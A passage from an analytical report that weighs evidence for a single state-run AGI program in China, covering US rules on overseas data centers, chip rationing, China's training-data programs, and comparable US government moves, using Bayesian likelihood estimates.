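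This staggered pattern favors the export controls explanation over a central order, which would more likely have moved all the labs at the same time. The pattern isn't decisive, because officials were pressing all the labs to buy Chinese chips over the same period, and the labs with no alternative would have given in first.

The voluntary alliances fit the same explanation. At a Shanghai conference in July 2025, StepFun announced a group of model developers and chipmakers, including Huawei, Biren and Moore Threads, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Companies Showcase AI Advancements*. Moving a model from one type of Chinese chip to another is expensive. By November 2026, more than ten chipmakers could support a new SenseTime model on the day of its release, according to a Global Times article. The article calls for closer coordination, but the aim is to let customers run any model on any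 chip, which would help rival labs stay independent.

### The rule on overseas data centers

The earlier American controls covered the sale of chips, and Chinese companies avoided them by renting chips abroad. In January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud businesses. He also said Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data center capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies.

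BIS warned about this practice before banning any of it. In May 2025, it told suppliers that training models for Chinese companies could be a sign of prohibited military use (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). In June 2026, it issued guidance on the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, which lawyers considered a clarification (Liu 2026, *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*).

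The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, went much further. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that this also applies to chips a data center already has, if it later starts serving such a customer. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores 15,832, and

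12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

A lab with 758 H100s running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed would need about two years to repeat the largest Chinese training run. It could still rent chips abroad to run experiments or serve some customers.

A lab can't easily get around the limit by splitting a training run among several sites, because the rule adds together data centers that share resources or workloads. Using middlemen doesn't help much either, because the rule also covers foreign affiliates with a Chinese parent and customers that train models on behalf of Chinese companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS will consider license applications case by case, and some operators already serving Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

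### How lost access pushes labs together

Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, whom Kok and colleagues cite, estimates that overseas data centers supplied about 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. Losing future growth could be more serious. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that this overseas capacity would rise from about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. The expected increase of 1.8 million is as large as the estimated total inside China today.

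A startup that loses its rented chips in Malaysia has to look for others in China. Buying them is hard because SMIC's factories are 98 percent full, and Benjamin Ho of Maybank, a Malaysian bank, says buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. The alternative is to rent from companies that bought chips earlier. Ho expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to do best as firms compete for domestic capacity, and thinks startups like Moonshot and MiniMax are most at risk because they would have to rent from their rivals. The state telecom carriers could also rent chips to them.

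Within a year, most of China's labs might therefore be training in a few large data centers, some of them state-owned, on chips from one or two Chinese makers. Local officials might help struggling labs find space, and a national platform might match labs with data center owners. Each lab would still be training its own model, and would be there because it had nowhere else to train, but to an outside observer this would look much like a state gathering its labs for one program.

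The rule also concentrates chipmaking. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that foreign factories now need a license to supply certain advanced chips if the chips' designer isn't on an approved or authorized list, and that companies headquartered in China generally can't qualify as "authorized". Chinese designers have responded by working more with domestic suppliers, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). If officials do ration SMIC's output, the US rule has increased the number of companies that depend on their decisions.

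### Delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

Zhipu missed its November 2026 target for releasing its next flagship, GLM-5.5, according to two people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report. The model has roughly 3 trillion parameters. One of the sources said the new American rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model.

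The rule can't be the main reason for the missed date, since it took effect only that month. The same source partly blamed better safeguards against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic accused Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba of distilling its models in September. Moonshot has denied that the performance of its Kimi K3 came from distillation.

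Moonshot is more exposed to the rule because it rents its chips and prefers overseas providers. It released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person familiar with its operations said that this six-month interval could stretch to a year or more if Moonshot loses all its overseas capacity, and that K4 might not appear until around mid-2027. The company has reportedly canceled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. It is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

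In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the safeguards against distillation to slow smaller updates first, because they affect the refinement of existing models. He expects the loss of remote computing to matter more for flagship models, which need large pre-training runs. Among bigger companies, Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China", and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its plans for new data centers.

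These delays make it harder to tell why a lab has stopped training. If Moonshot, which has plenty of money, skipped its next large run, the American rule would be enough to explain it, without any order from Beijing. Moonshot's search for chips in Europe suggests that it still wants to train K4 itself. If it gave up while Chinese data centers had suitable chips to rent, the rule alone would not explain the decision.

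### When scarcity leads to a program

Chip scarcity could also lead a state to start a single AGI program. If a country has only enough chips for one or two competitive training runs, a government that wants to keep up may give them all to its best lab. South Korea's contestants told their government something similar before it planned a joint frontier project. American export controls and a single national program are therefore compatible explanations, since the controls could cause the program.

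The November rule gives Beijing a better reason to start a program, which might justify raising an estimate of 5 percent to, say, 8 percent. But the rule also makes shared data centers and rationed chips likely with or without a program, so seeing them should raise the estimate almost no further. The dependence among these signs is especially easy to overlook because their common cause is a decision made in Washington rather than Beijing.

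An increase in the supply of chips would distinguish scarcity from a single national program as the reason for rationing. If chips are rationed because they are scarce, rationing should ease as factories expand, and labs that can pay should get their chips. A single program would keep most of the additional chips even when there were enough for others. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) gives a target of 100,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which factories cut chips) within one to two years, up from fewer than 20,000. An analyst might assign a probability of 0.6 to most of the new supply going to one lab while rivals with money wait if there is a single program, and 0.03 if there is not. Seeing this happen would then raise the analyst's estimate that a single program exists from 5 percent to about 51 percent.

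Analysts can test for consolidation without waiting for the factories, by looking at which firms receive each new batch of imported chips. So far the recipients have been rivals. If the NDRC releases the 600,000 H200s held back from the mainland, the list of buyers will be a much larger test.

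## State pooling of training data

Labs need data as well as chips, and China's government bodies and state companies hold a great deal of it, from hospital files to power-grid readings. The central government has been trying to collect this data from separate offices and convert it into forms that AI developers can use. Pooled data is weaker evidence of a single AGI effort than pooled chips, because a state can give every lab a copy of the same dataset without having to choose among them, as it must with chips.

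### What the National Data Administration can order

The duties of the National Data Administration, which opened in October 2023, include coordinating how others share and use data, according to Xinhua's *China sees accelerated growth in data value under three-year action plan* (2026). With the NDRC, it can write rules for public data, choose pilot cities and assign work to local data offices. It doesn't own the records of other ministries or private companies.

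Under the April 2026 draft of the agency's main dataset policy, *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets*, local governments "shall" manage the work in their areas and arrange money to buy data. The draft only encourages leading companies to open datasets to the rest of their industry.

Other ministries have their own programs. The industry ministry started separate pilots for industrial datasets in March 2026 (Tang, 2026, *Industrial Data Foundation to Boost AI-powered Manufacturing*). The NDRC's *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* (2025) set out a common system for identifying and finding data but did not name the ministries that would enforce it.

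### Data exchanges

China's data exchanges are marketplaces under state supervision. Guiyang set up the first in 2014, and Shanghai and Shenzhen followed in 2021 and 2022. Sellers offer data such as company records, maps and traffic data. Newspim (2026), a South Korean news agency, explains how a city's traffic data could help a navigation company predict jams, a carmaker train self-driving software and a retailer choose shop sites.

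In a typical trade, the seller describes the product and shows that it has the right to sell the data. The exchange checks the seller and lists the product, then the buyer and seller agree on a price and conditions. The seller delivers a copy or lets the buyer's software request fresh data as needed. *Databases Centralized for AI Development* (Hoffman, 2026) explains that the exchange verifies the participants and keeps a record that officials can audit.

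Most data changes hands outside the data exchanges. Chinese estimates from the early 2020s commonly put the exchanges' share at under 5 percent. Macao News' *Planners set ‘Digital China’ agenda as data reforms take centre stage* (2026) gives a projection of 198.9 billion yuan for the whole data market in 2025, so at 5 percent the exchanges would have handled about 10 billion yuan.

Companies have good reasons to deal directly. A buyer who needs a particular dataset usually knows who has it, and a private contract avoids the exchange's checks and fees. Prices are also hard to set, since a dataset's value depends on its use and a buyer can't judge it properly without seeing it. Mei Hong, a computer scientist quoted in People's Daily's *'Digital China' the priority for 2026* (2026), wants clearer data rights and a way to set prices. Some sellers may also dislike the audit trail. Hoffman points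 out that exchanges must give data to the police and state security bodies on demand, although the same law covers companies that trade privately.

### Licenses for public data

Under trial rules that the NDRC and the National Data Administration issued in January 2025, a government body can license an operator to turn the body's records into products. It must choose the operator by tender or another competitive procedure, and the license should normally last no more than five years. The operator must offer its products to the market on fair terms. Public services and charities pay nothing for the data, while businesses may have to pay a fee within limits the government sets.

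Many of the operators are state companies. ITHome counts more than 100 local data groups, covering almost every province. China National Data Group, a new central enterprise, opened on October 20, 2026, with 30 billion yuan of registered capital. *China's National Data Group* (Stokols, 2026) describes it as an attempt to consolidate local exchanges and provincial groups that some considered ineffective. SASAC holds 20 percent of the company, the three telecom carriers 15 percent each, the two power-grid companies 12.5 percent each, and a company from Xiong'an, the new city where the group is based, 10 percent.

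Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) calls the group a "national team for data services" and reports its promise to supply datasets to the AI industry. According to the state broadcaster China National Radio (2026), the group won't replace the market, and private and local companies will work on data processing, models and applications. At the launch, the technology site iXBT (2026) noted that the group had not disclosed its projects or how anyone would get access to its data.

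Two of the group's shareholders, China Mobile and China Telecom, train their own models and might hope for favorable treatment. That would help two of the country's weaker developers, which a state in a hurry to reach AGI would be unlikely to choose. The group's creation should barely change an analyst's estimate of the probability that a single national AGI effort exists. If the group had a 60 percent chance of being created with such an effort and a 50 percent chance without one, its creation would raise an estimate of 5 percent to just under 6 percent.

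### The "high-quality dataset" program

Officially, a high-quality dataset is a processed collection of data that developers can use directly to train AI models and that improves their performance. The national standards of August 2025 also require a "correct" viewpoint and rule out content that violates "socialist core values". Hoffman describes three tiers of data. General knowledge comes from sources such as encyclopedias and websites, professional knowledge comes from papers and industry reports, and specialist knowledge, the most sensitive tier, comes from organizations' internal systems.

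The National Data Administration adopted the final version of its plan on June 3, 2026, and published it on June 8. The plan covers 19 fields, including manufacturing, healthcare, finance, education and public security, and five newer areas such as robotics and self-driving vehicles. Its six lines of work are supply, labeling, quality, applications, management, and ways to make money from data. Its main target, which is vague, is for China to have "a number of" datasets by the end of 2028 that have proved useful in key fields.

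Labeling means adding information that a model can learn from, such as the outline of a tumor on a scan or an expert's solution to a problem. Seven cities serve as pilot bases for this work: Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei, Changsha, Haikou, Baoding and Datong. By the end of June 2026, they had 140,000 labeling workers and more than 119 petabytes (PB) of labeled data, according to 吴 and 刘 (2026), in *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集12万个*. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, so this is about 850 gigabytes per worker. Nobody could read that much plain text, so much of the data must be images, video or sensor readings, or the work of automatic tools.

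The table combines the official totals that Hoffman, 吴 and 刘, and ITHome's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集超 12.6 万个，总体量超 1815PB* (2026) report.

| Date | High-quality datasets | Total volume |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Over 35,000 | Over 400 PB |
| June 2026 | About 120,000 | Over 1,565 PB |
| Late August 2026 | Over 126,000 | Over 1,815 PB |

Some of this growth may be old data with a new label. In September 2025, a month after the national standards came out, the China Academy of Industrial Internet (2025) wrote that the concept of a high-quality industrial dataset was still unclear and the grading standards incomplete. Local targets also suggest that officials count different things. The city of Beijing aims for only 200 such datasets for its advanced industries by 2028, to serve 100 industry models and AI agents, according to 聯合新聞網's *北京力爭 建200個高精尖數據集*.

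### What a frontier lab would gain

A token of ordinary text takes up roughly 4 bytes, so the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train V3 would occupy about

14.8 × 10¹² × 4 = 5.9 × 10¹³ bytes, or 0.059 PB

The official total of 1,815 PB is about 31,000 times as large, but that doesn't mean Chinese labs could have 31,000 times as much to learn from. An hour of video at 5 megabits per second takes up as much space as 560 million tokens of text, but its transcript might come to 12,000 tokens.

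The official totals don't separate text from video and sensor data. Even if only 0.1 percent were text, that would be about 450 trillion tokens, or 30 times what V3 used. The program might therefore be useful to a frontier lab, though much of that text could be duplicates, forms or machine logs.

The kind of data in demand is better evidence of the program's purpose. In March 2026 Beijing's economy and information technology bureau listed datasets the city wanted. Its entries on robotics and models of the physical world included recordings of people operating robots remotely, the positions of joints in robot hands, and the sound of fans and electrical faults in telecom equipment rooms. Labs that build general language models, by contrast, mostly need varied text, computer code, and tasks with answers that software or experts can check.

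The national plan does cover some of what those labs need, including datasets for long reasoning and complex planning, and more labeling by experts. It could also give labs legal access to more books and articles. The April draft proposed widening fair use, which lets people use copyrighted work without permission. According to Securities Times (2026), the final text instead promotes the "orderly" use of copyrighted works in training, with better rules for permission and for sharing the income.

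The program would probably be a useful supplement to the data a language-model lab already collects. It could matter far more if AGI comes from robots that learn in the physical world, as many of the Chinese scientists Qian cites expect. The internet has no store of robot experience comparable to its store of text, but a government with influence over factories and hospitals could help create one.

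### Why the data stays scattered

ITHome reports that the National Data Administration has repeatedly described data holders as unwilling, afraid or unable to share. A ministry that gives away its records loses some of its influence, and an official who approves a release may be blamed for a leak. The April draft would protect officials who acted with due care, which addresses the fear of blame but does little about the ministry's loss of influence.

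Ownership is also hard to settle. A hospital record is about a patient, is stored on the hospital's computers, and may have been structured by a software company. Since 2022, Chinese policy has separated the rights to hold data, use it, and sell products based on it. This avoids naming a single owner, but people can still disagree about who has which right and who gets paid. In November 2026, the National Data Administration was still asking for comments on 12 measures about training data, payment and liability, etnet reported.

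Privacy law is another obstacle to pooling data. China's Personal Information Protection Law generally requires consent or another legal basis for processing personal data, and it sets stricter conditions for sensitive information such as medical records. The law does not cover properly anonymized data, but removing everything that could identify a patient may also remove details that a model needs.

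The Chinese government wants organizations to share data through "trusted data spaces", systems in which they share data under agreed rules, often without handing over the original files. The National Data Administration (国家数据局) calls for more than 100 of them by 2028 in its *可信数据空间发展行动计划（2024—2028年）* (2024). A national platform for managing datasets began a trial in April 2026. Hoffman writes that it is meant to bring together data from across government for training AI, but the functions she lists are mostly those of a catalog: suppliers publish and evaluate datasets, users search for them, and officials monitor the work.

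The government officially describes this arrangement as "physically distributed but logically centralized". It used the same phrase in 2015 for sharing data among its departments, and eleven years later it is still working to achieve that. The delay is weak evidence against an urgent national program, because the program's leaders would have had a strong reason to overrule the ministries. They might, however, have done so quietly for one lab while everyone else kept waiting for data.

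Hoffman thinks the plan also serves social control, because better shared data would improve policing and the social credit system, which records whether people and companies follow rules. That would explain why public security is among the 19 fields, even if there is no AGI program.

### Access rules that would matter

Selling data to any buyer is consistent with industrial policy, and most of the published program works this way. The April draft urges model companies, government departments and state enterprises to budget for data purchases. If the state meant to give the data to a chosen lab, it would have little need to create a market for it.

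Reserving data for state enterprises would fit industrial policy or security control. For example, a grid company might share its readings only with other state companies because an enemy could use them to plan an attack. The frontier labs are private, so such a rule would keep the data from the organizations most likely to build AGI.

Pooled data would fit a single national effort only if the state gave it to one lab and withheld it from rivals. Even then, the number of fields it covers matters. The "national team" platforms of 2017 also gave companies special access to public data, but each only in its own field. It would be much more unusual for one frontier lab to receive medical, legal, industrial and scientific records that no other lab could get. Suppose an analyst thinks this has a 30 percent chance of happening if a single effort exists and a 3 percent chance if it doesn't. Learning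 that it had happened would raise her estimate that such an effort exists from 5 percent to about 34 percent.

An order making rival labs such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot give their private data to a common lab would be stronger evidence still. Each lab has data that the others would like, including users' conversations, records of failed experiments, and collections of training tasks. The usual reasons for opening public records would not explain such an order. If its probability is 0.4 with a national AGI program and 0.01 without one, the order would raise the estimated probability of a program from 5 percent to about 68 percent.

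Outsiders might easily miss an exclusive transfer of public data. All the text DeepSeek used for V3 would fit on three 20-terabyte hard drives, and a lab that received such data would have no reason to mention it. The absence of reports is therefore much weaker evidence against state pooling of data than against state pooling of chips. An order to hand over private data would be harder to hide because several companies would lose something valuable. The first access terms that National Data Group publishes should at least show whether private labs can buy its data under the same conditions as its shareholders.

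## The same tests applied to the United States

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI openly train competing frontier models, so an analyst can be nearly certain that there is no single American AGI effort. Yet many Americans would conclude that China had a national AGI program if its head of state security took charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" five days after the country's leading AI companies signed an accord with Xi Jinping. The United States did the equivalent in autumn 2026. A method that points to a single national effort in the United States is too sensitive, and would probably point to one in China whether or not it existed.

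### The commission's proposal and what became of it

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved, made an AGI program the first of its 32 recommendations. The commissioners wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and to have the Pentagon give the program a "DX" rating. Suppliers must fill DX orders before any others, as they did for the Manhattan Project's AAA orders. The rating would therefore have given the program much of one of the five features, first claim on frontier-grade chips.

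The rest of the plan was vague. Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that it gave no specific investment strategy. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had suggested the idea, said in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the government would work through contracts with companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He also argued that the United States should assume China might surprise it at any time, rather than wait for intelligence agencies to report that China had pulled ahead. This argument rests on the harm of failing to detect a Chinese lead, so it would hold even if China had no program.

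Congress did not set up the program. A year later, the commission's main public recommendations included a "Quantum First" goal for 2030 but no AGI program, although The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* mentions one recommendation on AI and other advanced technologies in a classified annex. The commission's March 2026 staff paper, *Two Loops*, repeated the 2024 definition of AGI but located China's advantage in open models and factory data.

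The Chinese political adviser Zhang Yunquan made a very similar proposal in 2024, when he called for teams like those that built China's nuclear bomb. Neither he nor the commission could commit a government to anything, so both proposals deserve a likelihood ratio close to 1.

### The Genesis Mission and Stargate

In November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department is building a platform that links the supercomputers of its 17 national laboratories with commercial cloud services, federal scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories. In December, 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and xAI, signed agreements to take part.

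The mission joins compute, data and rival firms under one department, so it looks more like a single effort than most of China's projects. But it aims to speed up research in fields such as fusion and materials, and the companies still train their own models. Solstice, the largest machine planned for the laboratories, is to have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. That is about as much computing power as China's three telecom carriers reported in mid-2026, but American companies are building far more for themselves.

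One example is Stargate, which Trump announced at the White House in January 2025 with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. The companies planned to spend $500 billion (more than 3 trillion yuan) over four years on data centers for OpenAI. China reportedly plans to spend 2 trillion yuan on data centers over five years. Stargate's planned capacity is 10 gigawatts, roughly 50 times what Solstice would need.

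Trump offered to use emergency powers to help Stargate get electricity, but the government put in no money. SoftBank, a Japanese company, took responsibility for the financing, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, was also an initial shareholder. A secret national program would be unlikely to depend on foreign owners. Stargate concentrates compute in one lab because investors chose to back that lab. Anthropic and Google have arranged their own supply.

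### Shares in Intel and talks with the labs

In August 2025 the government bought nearly 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, without taking a board seat. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) lists many similar deals, including $2 billion for stakes in nine quantum computing companies and $874 million for seven semiconductor companies. Industrial policy explains these deals well, since they spread money across competing firms in several industries.

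The government has also discussed owning part of the AI labs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first pitched the idea to Trump in 2025, according to CNA's *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports*. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported talks about a 5 percent stake in OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake* explains that a public fund might hold the shares and pay dividends to citizens, as Alaska does with its oil money. At the $1 trillion valuation OpenAI hoped to reach, the stake would be worth $50 billion. As a share of the company, it would be more than 15 times the size of the Chinese AI fund's reported first stake in DeepSeek.

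The Brussels Times' *OpenAI proposes a 5% stake to the US Government* reports that Altman wanted other leading labs to make the same arrangement. But Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). The Congressional Research Service found that the White House had released no details of its discussions as of July. Neither the accord nor the Force that followed in the autumn involved shares.

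A Senate bill, S. 4825, would go much further by making certain AI companies give a public fund half their equity, along with voting rights and board seats. If it passed, one federal commission would have a large say in several rival labs. The bill is meant to share wealth, but those powers could later be used for something else, so an analyst should give its passage more weight than a 5 percent stake. The companies would probably challenge it in court.

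### Limits on foreign access to Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, its most advanced models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to The Straits Times. The government lifted the restriction on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards. In July only some "trusted" American organizations could use Mythos, which is designed for cybersecurity work. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI also delayed a model's wider launch in June at the administration's request.

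This is the clearest American example of closed results. It also showed that one government order could take a lab's best products off the market worldwide. That was a stronger public display of power over a lab's models than anything Beijing had done to DeepSeek. But Anthropic did not have to show its weights to other labs or change what it trained. Security control explains both this episode and China's draft export rules of October.

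### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common government auditor or testing method. The accord covers how companies check their models, and each company still decides which models to build.

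The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. The order does not apply to older documents, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). A Chinese analyst who counts mentions of superintelligence in American documents will therefore find a sudden jump in October 2026, even if no laboratory has changed its plans. Mentions of AGI in Chinese documents are similarly hard to interpret because the Chinese term is ambiguous.

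On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and the other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the head of the federal personnel office. According to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, Trump tasked it with "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep the United States ahead. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* explains that it will not work as a research laboratory and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It will also consult religious organizations and consumer groups, which would be unusual for the managers of a secret weapons program.

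Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." An intelligence chief with that view could be a natural choice to run a national program if the government created one. So far he has authority to coordinate agencies, but none over the labs' chips or researchers.

### SpaceX's purchase of xAI

In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in a share deal that valued the lab at about $250 billion. SpaceX launches American spy satellites and carries astronauts for NASA. If a Chinese rocket company with similar contracts had bought one of China's leading labs, foreign observers could easily have read the purchase as the military taking over AI research.

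Elon Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI, which is enough to explain their merger. xAI needed a lot of money for chips, SpaceX had a profitable business, and Musk wanted to put data centers in orbit. The merger did not move any other lab's researchers or chips to xAI. The case shows why it helps to check who controls both companies before attributing a merger to the government.

### The five features

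| Move | One command over rival labs | Frontier compute reserved | Researchers moved | Rival training stopped | Results closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | No | Proposed, through the DX rating | No | No | No |
| Genesis Mission | No; companies signed agreements | Only public machines, for science | No | No | For sensitive work |
| Stargate | No | A large private pool for one lab | No | No | No |
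| Intel stake and talks with labs | No | No | No | No | No |
| Limits on Anthropic's models | No; power over access only | No | No | No | To foreigners |
| White House accord | Shared safety standards only | No | No | No | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | No; it coordinates agencies | No | No | No | No |
| SpaceX and xAI | One owner, one lab | No | No | No | No |

A careless analyst could still turn this list into an alarming estimate. Suppose she starts with a 5 percent probability that the United States has a single AGI effort, and gives each of the first seven moves a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Their combined ratio is 1.5⁷, or about 17, which raises her estimate to 47 percent.

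She mistakenly treats the moves as independent. The access limits, the accord and the Force all followed growing alarm about what the newest models could do, and most of the seven moves came from one president who likes deals with large companies. She also leaves out the rivalry between the labs. If the seven moves together deserve a ratio of 1.5, and the probability of seeing five labs openly train competing models is 0.1 with a single effort and 0.95 without one, her estimate falls to about 0.8 percent. If she includes the rivalry when she judges the United States but leaves it out when she judges China, much of the difference she finds between the two countries will come from that inconsistency.

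### How Chinese officials and analysts read these moves

Chinese technology media widely called the Genesis Mission an "AI Manhattan Project". The executive order's wording encouraged the comparison, but it described the government's ambition, not how the government had organized the work.

Premier Li Qiang was more careful and didn't name the United States. At a Shanghai conference in July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI plan, he warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. His complaint about concentration fits several dominant firms at least as well as a single state program.

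Chinese authorities had a more specific fear about Anthropic's Mythos, that Washington might use the model against Chinese interests, according to two Reuters sources quoted in The Straits Times. State media voiced similar concerns, and Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, said that China needed to develop its own Mythos. Zhou sells security software to the Chinese government, so he had a commercial interest in raising the alarm, much as American lab leaders do when they warn about China.

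None of these readings requires the United States to have a single AGI effort. Washington could use Mythos against China while Anthropic's rivals remained free to train their own models. But the fear could still lead China to consolidate, because Chinese officials who believe they face an American national program have more reason to organize one. American analysts could then cite the Chinese program as proof that they had been right about China.

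### Whether the two countries deserve different ratios

Companies disclose more in the United States. Intel published the terms of the government's stake, whereas the terms of DeepSeek's first round came mostly from unnamed sources. This difference matters most when a sign is missing. In the earlier example, outsiders would learn of an order to stop a healthy lab's largest training run only one time in five, so hearing of none barely lowered the estimate, from 5 percent to about 4.5 percent. That rate may be right for China, but if outsiders would learn of such an order nine times in ten in the United States, hearing of none there would lower the estimate from 5 percent to about 2.9 percent. Weaker disclosure in China is no reason to give an order a higher ratio there once an analyst has confirmed it.

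American disclosure has limits too, since the public can't read the commission's classified recommendation of 2025.

The meaning of an official request depends partly on whether a company can challenge it in court. An American company can sue over an order, as Anthropic did in March 2026 after the Pentagon labeled it a supply chain risk. Private plaintiffs can also obstruct cooperation between labs. Crowell & Moring reports that some have already filed antitrust suits over an alleged agreement among AI companies to "pace" development. A Chinese founder has much less chance of winning against the central government, so a "voluntary" agreement there may be an order. An analyst can therefore reasonably give the same announcement a somewhat higher ratio in China. The adjustment should be modest, since Anthropic obeyed the June order at once, and officials in both countries can make life difficult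 for a company that refuses them.

Differences in state ownership also justify different ratios, but they often make the American sign stronger. State funds routinely buy into Chinese AI companies, while a federal stake in a frontier lab would be new. If an analyst gives such a stake a probability of 0.6 under a single American effort and 0.3 otherwise, the ratio is 2, compared with 1.5 for the Chinese fund's purchase in the earlier example. Similarly, China Mobile builds data centers as part of its business, but a federal agency's purchase of a large commercial cloud company would be much harder to explain.

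An analyst may therefore use different ratios for the two countries if she can say how often the act would happen in each, with and without a program. A general belief that Beijing controls everything belongs in her starting estimate, where it counts only once, and does not justify different ratios.

The Force's report is due around February 1, 2027. If it recommended a DX rating for one lab's chips and the government agreed, her estimate for the United States should rise about as much as her estimate for China would after an equivalent order from Beijing.
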